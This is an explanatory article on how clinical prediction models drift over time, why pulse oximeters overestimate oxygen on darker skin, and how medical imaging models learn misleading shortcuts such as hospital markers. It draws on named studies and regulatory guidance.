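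The main reason was that kidney injury became less common. Its rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). If nothing else had changed, a patient given a 10% risk by the models would have had a true risk of about 8% by the end. The overstatement also depended on the modelling method. It grew year by year in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link this difference to changes in how strongly each input was associated with kidney injury, which affected some methods more than others.

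EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the formula predicted 5.6%, overstating the risk by about a third. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. The average prediction rose because surgeons were operating on patients with more recorded risk factors, but patients with the same risk factors were surviving more often than before. A surgeon who trusted the formula in 2011 might have turned away people who would very probably have lived.

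When a model triggers an alert above a risk threshold, drift can be measured in extra missed cases and false alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Of every 100 patients, 11 would develop sepsis. At a threshold of 10%, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients than it would have on patients from 2008 to 2010. A model trained with a method designed to cope with shift, which used unlabeled data from the later years, missed about as many cases as one trained the ordinary way on data up to 2016.

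*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at several hospitals. The models' AUROCs, which measure how well they rank patients by risk, were stable over the years, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The shift had no effect on net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones. Calibration drift does harm mainly when it moves many patients' predicted risks across the threshold at which staff act, and a small drift may not do that.

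*Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination in the clinical systems it monitored. The AUROC remained acceptable for long periods, so a hospital that watched only that measure would have had no warning. The decline was fairly weakly linked to changes in patients' demographics and in the frequency of the outcome. It was more strongly linked to missing inputs, late data and changes in which measurements were available, which often came first.

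This seems to contradict Davis and colleagues, who found that the rate of kidney injury mattered a great deal. The difference may be that they worked with past admissions, whereas a live model also depends on a data feed that can arrive late or incomplete. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a routine update to the record software that changes how it defines an input, without anyone telling the model's users.

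The repair depends on which of these has happened. If the outcome has only become rarer, a hospital can rescale the predictions without changing the rest of the model. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, it needs to retrain the model on recent patients, though their records may already reflect what staff did in response to the model. If a laboratory feed has broken, the hospital needs to fix the feed, because retraining would only fit the model to faulty data. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance starts to slip, not just once or twice a year, which requires the hospital to monitor performance.

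## Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Pulse oximeters produce data that arrive complete and on time but contain an error that is larger for some patients than for others. This error is harder to notice than a broken laboratory feed, which leaves missing values that a hospital can see.

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It is a measuring device, not a model trained to predict outcomes, but it can fail in a similar way. The manufacturer fits its calibration curve to data from volunteers, so the curve can be inaccurate for patients who differ from them. Other models, such as early warning scores and sepsis alerts, also use the readings, so errors in the readings become errors in their inputs.

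### From red light to a percentage

Oxygen saturation is the share of hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, that has oxygen bound to it. The most accurate way to measure it is to analyze blood drawn from an artery, which gives the arterial saturation, SaO₂. Drawing arterial blood hurts, and each sample reflects only one moment, so hospitals mostly rely on estimates from pulse oximeters, called SpO₂.

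The oximeter shines red light, at a wavelength of about 660 nanometers, and infrared light, at about 940 nanometers, through the finger. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than hemoglobin with oxygen. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, but the difference is smaller. So blood with less oxygen absorbs more red light relative to infrared.

Most of the light lost in a finger is absorbed by skin, bone and veins, which reveal nothing about the arteries. The device separates out the arteries by using the heartbeat. Each beat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the sensor dips. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, put this pulsing part at 2% to 5% of the total absorption. For each color, the device divides the size of the dip (AC)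 by the average light level (DC), and then takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀).

Dividing the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by its average (DC) is meant to cancel out the effect of skin pigment. If pigment blocks half of the red light, AC and DC both halve, and the fraction AC/DC stays the same.

In theory, the saturation follows from R by the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through an absorbing substance. But the formula also needs the distances that the red and infrared light travel inside the finger, which the device can't measure. Manufacturers therefore calibrate by experiment. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, staff draw arterial blood at each step, and engineers fit a curve that converts R into a saturation. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated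 bias in pulse oximetry*, write it as a straight line:

SpO₂ = C₁ − C₂ × R.

For example, if C₁ is 110 and C₂ is 25, an R of 0.72 gives a reading of 92% and an R of 0.68 gives 93%. Anything that lowers R by 0.04 raises the reading by one percentage point.

### Why melanin does not cancel out

The division would remove the effect of melanin, the main pigment in skin, if each lamp emitted a single wavelength, because melanin doesn't pulse with the heartbeat. But oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a longer average wavelength, at which hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This makes the dip in the red signal shallower, which lowers R and raises the reading.

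A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the red LED emits equal amounts of light at 650 and 670 nanometers, and each heartbeat absorbs 1.2% of the first and 0.8% of the second. Without melanin, the red fraction is 1.0%. If melanin lets through 40% of the first and 60% of the second, the fraction becomes

(0.4 × 1.2% + 0.6 × 0.8%) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.96%.

R is now 4% too low, so on the calibration line above, a patient whose saturation is 88% gets a reading of about 89%. The error shrinks when the blood is fully oxygenated, because oxygenated hemoglobin absorbs about the same amount of light at both wavelengths.

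In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with nail polish. They chose a polish that, like melanin, absorbs more light at shorter wavelengths, and it shifted the center wavelength of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometers. They then pumped human blood through artificial fingers and took readings at eight levels of oxygen saturation, through clear glass and through glass coated with the polish. Through the coated glass, a standard oximeter gave falsely high readings at low saturations. A prototype using lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength, gave the same readings through both.

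They repeated the comparison on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. One LED oximeter read 3.3 points too high on average for the dark-skinned group and 1.0 for the light-skinned group. A second read 3.1 and 2.3 points too high, while the lasers were within 0.3 points for both groups. The results agree with the theory, but the study was small, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. The second LED oximeter's 2.3-point error on light skin also needs an explanation other than melanin.

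*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale patches of skin. The researchers could compare the two on the same animal, which kept the blood the same and avoided differences between people. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen through pigmented skin.

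The pig experiment is good evidence that pigment itself distorts the reading, but it can't show how much of the distortion comes from the spread of LED wavelengths. Pigmented skin also scatters light differently. Al-Halawani and colleagues point out that the calibration curve relies on a fixed ratio between the path lengths of red and infrared light, which may not hold across skin tones. Poor circulation weakens the pulse signal, and several studies suggest that it worsens the error on dark skin. Researchers broadly agree that many oximeters read too high on dark skin when oxygen is low, but they disagree about how much each mechanism contributes and therefore about whether lasers would remove the whole error.

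Calibration volunteers are also mostly light-skinned, about 85% of a typical group according to Benner and colleagues. This creates a distribution shift for patients with darker skin, because the relation between R and saturation differs from the one the curve was fitted to. The usual remedy, adding data from the underrepresented group, would help less than it normally does. If the curve is right for light skin and reads one point high for dark skin, recalibrating on equal numbers of both would make it read half a point low for light skin and half a point high for dark skin. The gap would still be one point, because R carries no separate information about skin tone.

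### Low oxygen behind an acceptable reading

Researchers had reported pulse oximeter errors on dark skin since at least 1987, but the problem became widely known only in December 2020, through *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues. They compared paired oximeter readings and arterial blood tests from two groups of hospital patients to find occult hypoxemia, dangerously low arterial oxygen despite an acceptable oximeter reading. They defined it as an arterial saturation below 88% with a reading of 92% to 96%. In both groups, it was almost three times as common among Black patients as among White patients.

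Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They paired the first arterial blood test from each of 87,971 hospital encounters in five US databases with the last oximeter reading in the five minutes before it. They counted any reading of 88% or more as acceptable, and by this broader definition 6.8% of Black patients had occult hypoxemia, compared with 4.9% of White patients. For readings between 93% and 96%, the figures were 10.9% and 6.5%.

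The ratio between Black and White patients thus drops from almost three to about 1.4, largely because the definitions differ. Including readings of 88% to 92% adds many patients whose arterial oxygen is just below the cut-off, and a small random error can hide the low oxygen in a patient of any race. A meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues, which Benner and colleagues use, put the pooled ratio at 1.84.

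All these studies rely on arterial blood tests that doctors chose to order. In the data of Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, doctors ordered the test in 5.6% of White patients' encounters and 2.8% of Black patients' encounters, although the two groups had lung and circulatory problems of similar severity. The tested patients may therefore not represent the untested ones, and the researchers suspect that hospitals missed more cases among the groups they tested less.

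### Measuring the skin instead of recording race

The studies of hospital records used race as a stand-in for skin tone, which nobody had measured. Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured it in the EXAKT study, published in January 2026 as *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models of cheap fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had lent to covid-19 patients at home. The participants were 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. Before each routine arterial blood sample, staff put two of the five models on the patient's fingers, which produced 11,018 oximeter readings paired with blood results.

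To measure skin tone, the researchers held a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected color, against the back of the hand. From lightness L* and yellowness b*, they calculated the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*].

A lower angle means darker skin. The researchers deliberately recruited more people with dark skin than a random sample would include, and compared a typical dark skin tone (−44°) with a typical light one (46°).

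At the same arterial saturation, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin. The health service had told covid patients to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, so a higher reading gave no warning. Among patients with an arterial saturation of 92% or less, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the model, the risk of missing a case this way was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

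The choice of oximeter mattered as much as skin tone. The best oximeter missed 7.6% of cases on dark skin, while the worst missed 26.9% on light skin. A health service could have prevented many missed cases in patients of all skin tones by buying a different oximeter.

### How one point becomes a large gap

Suppose an oximeter's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, its readings are correct on light skin and one point too high on dark skin. Patients call for help if the reading is 94% or less. The table gives the share of patients who get a higher reading and so don't call.

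| Arterial saturation | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 16% | 31% |
| 91% | 7% | 16% |
| 90% | 2% | 7% |

For a patient at 92%, the random error has to exceed two points to hide the problem on light skin, but only one point on dark skin. Errors above one point are much more common than errors above two, so nearly twice as many cases are missed on dark skin. For sicker patients, misses are rarer but the ratio of missed cases between dark and light skin is higher. The ratio also rises if the device is more precise. With a standard deviation of one point, the device would miss 2% of cases at 92% on light skin and 16% on dark skin, a sevenfold difference. A wide range of ratios like the one in EXAKT is therefore unsurprising.

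The same bias reduces false alarms for patients with dark skin. Among patients with a true saturation of 96%, who don't need help, 16% of those with light skin would get a reading of 94% or less, compared with 7% of those with dark skin.

Manufacturers and regulators judge accuracy mainly by the root mean square error, A_RMS, which combines the average error with the spread:

A_RMS = √(bias² + SD²).

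In the example, A_RMS is 2.0 points for light skin and 2.2 for dark skin. Both figures are well below the 3-point limit that US regulators recommend for clip sensors, even though one group has about twice as many missed cases. Similarly, EXAKT found no clear pattern in A_RMS across skin tones in real devices, because random error made up most of it.

Benner and colleagues did a similar calculation with pooled figures from hospital studies. The average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. At a reading of 94%, these figures imply a 14% chance of occult hypoxemia for Black patients and 7% for White patients. White patients' risk would rise from 7% to about 10% if they had Black patients' average error, and to about 11% if they had Black patients' standard deviation instead. The spread therefore matters as much as the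 bias, and subtracting a point from every reading on dark skin would fix only part of the problem. EXAKT supports this, because the oximeters' AUROC for detecting low oxygen tended to fall as skin got darker, which a constant error could not cause.

The calculation assumes that the errors are the same at every saturation, but in EXAKT all five oximeter models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. It still reproduces the observed ratio quite well, giving 2.1 compared with 1.84. Benner and colleagues also predict that single-wavelength light would cut occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. This prediction is much more speculative, because they drew a line through the average errors of two racial groups, used melanin measurements from different people, and extended the line to skin with no melanin.

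### What recorded race gets right and wrong

Studies using recorded race and studies measuring skin tone mostly find errors in the same direction, so the finding is unlikely to be a side effect of how hospitals treat Black patients. Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 11 fingertip oximeters, nine of which performed worse on the volunteers with the darkest skin, as measured by spectrophotometer. The evidence is less consistent when researchers judged skin tone by eye. Of two earlier hospital studies of about 400 patients each, one found larger errors on darker skin and the other found no effect.

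The effect sizes in EXAKT and the hospital-record studies can't be compared directly. EXAKT's ratio of up to 7.1 compares two widely separated skin tones, while the hospital-record studies compare racial groups that each include a wide range of skin tones, which probably obscures the effect of pigment. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as illness, circulation or the brand of oximeter their hospitals use.

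Wong, Charpignon and colleagues calculated that the risk of occult hypoxemia reached 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients and 97% for Black patients. A hospital that corrected for race by using these as separate thresholds would over-treat light-skinned patients recorded as Black and miss dark-skinned patients recorded as something else. Even measured skin tone is imperfect. EXAKT measured it on the back of the hand, and Pologe and colleagues note that dark skin is often much paler beyond the base of the nail, so a small change in the clip's position can change how much melanin the light passes through.

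EXAKT may have exaggerated the errors of home oximeters because it tested them on critically ill people, whose fingers often have poor circulation. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less. The study did not assess the more sophisticated oximeters on hospital monitors, so its results don't carry over to them.

### Treatment, risk scores and labels

A reading that is too high can delay treatment. Pologe and colleagues cite studies from the covid-19 pandemic and from intensive care as evidence that patients with darker skin received too little oxygen because their readings were too high. The error can also affect who qualifies for oxygen at home. Medicare covers it for patients with a saturation below 88%, and Putcha and colleagues report that since 2023 Medicare has explicitly accepted oximeter readings as proof. A patient with an arterial saturation of 87% and a reading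 of 89% would not qualify.

The link with deaths is less clear. In the study by Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 20.6% of Black patients with occult hypoxemia died in the hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. For White patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. Patients with occult hypoxemia also had worse organ dysfunction scores a day after the blood test, when adjusted for age, sex and earlier scores. Undetected low oxygen may have damaged their organs. But severe illness can also disturb the reading, for example by weakening the pulse in the finger, and the researchers say they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data.

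A faulty reading affects a prediction model differently depending on whether it is an input or part of the label. Suppose the ward alert described at the beginning adds 0.2 to the exponent in its risk formula for every percentage point of saturation lost. If the oximeter reads one point too high, a patient whose predicted risk should be 11% gets 9.2%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the pager doesn't go off. An external validation could catch this error if the label is sound and the analysts compare results by skin tone, because they would find more missed deteriorations among patients with dark skin.

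The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index estimates the danger from a blood clot in the lungs. Putcha and colleagues note that researchers validated it with arterial blood tests, but that popular online calculators accept an oximeter reading instead. The formula is unchanged, but one of its inputs now has errors that depend on skin tone.

An error in the label is harder to find. Part of the organ-dysfunction score used in Sepsis-3 compares the oxygen in a patient's arterial blood with the oxygen they are breathing. If there is no blood test, an analyst can substitute the oximeter reading. Suppose the analyst divides the reading by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes and counts a result below 315 as lung dysfunction. A patient breathing 30% oxygen with an arterial saturation of 94% should have a result of 313, which counts as dysfunction. If the oximeter reads 95%, the result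 is 317, which doesn't. If no other organ is failing, the record may show no sepsis.

If this happened more often to patients with dark skin, it would be label bias, and test data with equally faulty labels would not reveal it. Substitution might also be more common for Black patients, since they had arterial blood tests much less often.

The error in oximeter readings has been measured many times, but these effects on the ward alert and the sepsis label are inferred from how the formulas work, which doesn't show how many patients are affected. A one-point error changes the organ-dysfunction score only near a cut-off, and most patients with sepsis have other failing organs that would put them over the threshold anyway. For patients with both arterial blood and oximeter measurements, analysts could calculate the Sepsis-3 label from each and compare how often it changes by skin tone. They could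 then retrain the model on each set of labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for cost and illness.

### Counting interrupted breaths

Sleep medicine provides more direct evidence of a faulty reading distorting a score. In sleep apnea, a person's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during the night. Doctors grade its severity by the number of these events per hour, but under one common rule, an episode of weakened breathing counts only if the oximeter reading drops by at least four percentage points.

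Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham used two large US studies of sleep and heart health to compare this rule with measures that don't depend on oxygen. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), the share of airflow interruptions that met the four-point rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. A severity score based on heart rate had no comparable gap. It was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association.

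To produce this result, the error has to grow as oxygen falls. If an oximeter always read one point high, a fall from 96% to 92% would appear as a fall from 97% to 93%, which is still four points. But if the oximeter is right at 96% and shows 93% when the true value is 92%, it records a drop of three points and the event doesn't count. Pologe and colleagues found this pattern in their LED oximeters, and the weaker red signal in pigmented pig skin would have the same effect. For someone with six countable events an hour, missing a fifth of them would leave 4.8, just under the usual minimum of five for a diagnosis.

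Still, nobody drew arterial blood during these nights, so the Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less. Other studies have found no racial gap in the final diagnosis. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) compared the four-point rule with a looser one that accepts a three-point drop or a brief awakening. The choice of rule affected men and women differently, but its effect did not differ by race. Both rules rely on the oximeter, though, so the comparison could miss an error common to both. In *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, Black and White patients had similar numbers of events, although average oximeter readings were 1.6 points higher for Black patients after adjustment. That difference is close to the largest bias in EXAKT, but without blood samples it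 could equally be a real difference in oxygen.

### Testing rules and newer devices

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical oximeters for sale, recommended that at least 15% of a manufacturer's test volunteers have diverse skin pigmentation, including at least two people with dark skin. The recommendation was not binding, and two people are too few to reliably detect a one-point difference. A team led by Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have tested diverse groups without mentioning it in the summary, but hospitals could not have learned this from the summary.

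The international standard is no stricter. Its 2017 version requires only ten volunteers. Pologe and colleagues state that two of them must have dark skin, but Martin and colleagues state that the standard has no skin tone requirement.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed much more demanding tests in its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Manufacturers would test at least 150 healthy volunteers and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. They would use the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, to sort the volunteers into three groups, each with at least a quarter of the volunteers. They would also measure the ITA where the sensor touches the skin. A_RMS would have to be below 3 points. The difference in average error between groups, or across 100° of ITA, would have to be less than 1.5 points for arterial saturations above 85% and less than 3.5 points for saturations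 from 70% to 85%.

Martin and colleagues object that a difference of 1.5 points is at the top of the range they found, and that differences in that range were associated with far more missed cases on dark skin. The objection is sound, although the draft is somewhat stricter than it suggests. The manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the difference is below 1.5, so a device would normally need an estimate well under the limit to pass. EXAKT's comparison spans only 90° of ITA, and a difference of 1.5 points over 90° is about 1.7 over 100°, which would exceed the limit. But the hypothetical oximeter with a one-point bias could pass every test in the draft and still miss twice as many cases on dark skin. Limiting the difference in missed cases near the thresholds doctors use would address the problem more directly.

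Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues call the FDA's draft guidelines a great step forward but warn that they could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines them, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Benner and colleagues argue that recruiting more diverse volunteers can't correct an error that comes from the light source. Their argument applies to calibration more than to testing, since a diverse test group would at least reveal the error.

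The FDA has still not finalized the draft, so the 2013 guidance remains in effect. In October 2026, the agency listed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which it publishes only if resources permit, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft would not cover oximeters sold as general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

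Manufacturers have started to advertise accuracy across skin tones before the rules are final. Medtronic has received FDA clearance for a new signal processor that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. In July 2026 Philips received clearance for a reusable clip sensor with a stated A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That is much better than the 3% limit, but A_RMS did not reveal the differences in EXAKT. A sensor that reads one point high on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, would also have an A_RMS of 1.6%. Buyers would learn more from the average error and the share of missed cases for each skin tone.

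Lasers might deal with the cause, but Pologe and colleagues' prototype did not have FDA approval when they published their results. Benner and colleagues add that manufacturers would have to keep the beam from overheating the skin and may have little reason to redesign their products unless regulators demand smaller errors.

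## Experiments that show models relying on misleading cues

The nail-polish test of pulse oximeters could link the error to the light source because the researchers changed one thing and kept the blood, artificial fingers and sensor the same. Researchers studying models in working hospitals can seldom do this. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a research model's AUROC fell from 0.76 on its original test images to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set. Vaccination, disease severity, and patients' age and sex were all possible reasons for the drop, and the researchers could conclude only that the model might not generalize well.

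Researchers often use controlled experiments to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. They usually have to build the models themselves, though, and few if any of the models in the best-known experiments ever influenced a patient's treatment.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The 1990s project that produced the asthma rule compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma rule came from a less accurate system that produced plain, readable rules. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks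 must have learned the same pattern, so they never used them on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

The researchers could also have repaired the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. They decided against it because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home.

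The asthma pattern can be accurate and still dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die at home, but the hospital sends them to intensive care and only 6% die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 6% risk for patients with asthma who get the usual care. If doctors use that prediction to decide who can go home, they will send home people whose risk there is 20%. Testing the model on more of the hospital's patients won't reveal the problem, because those with asthma went to intensive care too. Correcting the asthma weight would probably lower the AUROC slightly. The asthma rule is a specification failure, and it could do harm without any distribution shift.

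Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at every curve. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

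The explanation for the asthma pattern is plausible, but it came from the doctors' judgment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors said the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Patients who arrive with milder pneumonia might be at lower risk even without intensive care. The records alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

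### Recognizing the hospital in a chest X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They tested the models on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University's network. They built the models for a simulated screening task, not for use on patients.

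A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure can exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If you pair a random X-ray that shows pneumonia with one that doesn't, nearly three-quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

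A network trained to recognize the hospital correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

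None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. Zech and colleagues ran a more direct test. They drew five samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how they divided the cases between the two hospitals. Their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gives these results.

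| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the hospitals where it trained. Making the rates unequal raised its score at those hospitals by up to 0.16 but lowered its score in Indiana, so a developer who tested only at the original hospitals would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

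The rise at the original hospitals is more certain than the fall in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The most extreme samples also contained only about ten pneumonia cases from one of the hospitals, so some of the fall may have come from less varied examples of the disease.

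Part of the difference between the hospitals in the original data came from the labels. Mount Sinai's labeling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

A model developed for a single hospital can also rely on shortcuts. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference only when they went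 through the images by hand.

A shortcut can predict a diagnosis at every hospital and still have no clinical use. Zech and colleagues cite the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A model can score well by detecting the drain, but the patients who need an alert are those who don't yet have a drain. Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis alert, the drain shows that a doctor has already acted. External validation would not reveal this problem because hospitals everywhere use drains.

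### COVID-19 detectors that read the margins

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. The researchers combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 older images from the NIH.

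DeGrave and colleagues reported that their model's AUROC fell from 0.992 on new images from its training sources to 0.76 on images from Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. They had expected models trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. But those models' AUROC fell from 0.995 on images from their own sources to 0.70 on the American and web images.

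The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to picking up accidental patterns, lost as much accuracy. The labels might also have meant different things across datasets, since images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while patients with a positive laboratory test can have clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

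They then swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, which raised the uninfected patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The infected patient's probability fell only from almost 100% to 99%, so the marker was not the only feature that affected the prediction. Few, if any, of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect when swapped. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the predicted odds more than 600-fold. These examples come from individual images, but they show that details with no medical meaning could greatly change the output.

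DeGrave and colleagues concluded that actual signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. About half of that performance disappeared on outside images, and some of the rest may have come from cues that the datasets shared. For example, a network can recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, at hospitals where it never trained. If infected patients differ from others in these respects both there and in the training data, the shortcut will raise the external AUROC too. The "minority" is therefore a reasonable inference, but they did not measure it directly.

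DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used these detectors rarely, if at all, partly because they usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one detector, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that better data made more difference than a better network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers a way to check a dataset before using it. The researchers trained small "detective" models that each respond only to a particular cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, other models could use that cue as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast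 shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

A detector can also keep its accuracy at other hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from its original source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets with different patients and a different mix of machines. At a fixed threshold, the model caught only about half of the cases. These AUROCs are far less impressive than 0.99 but much more believable, because many infected people have normal-looking lungs.

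### Equal test scores, different models

In Zech and colleagues' unbalanced samples, using the hospital as a cue improved the model's score. Models can also learn shortcuts when they would score just as well without them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training population but behave differently elsewhere.

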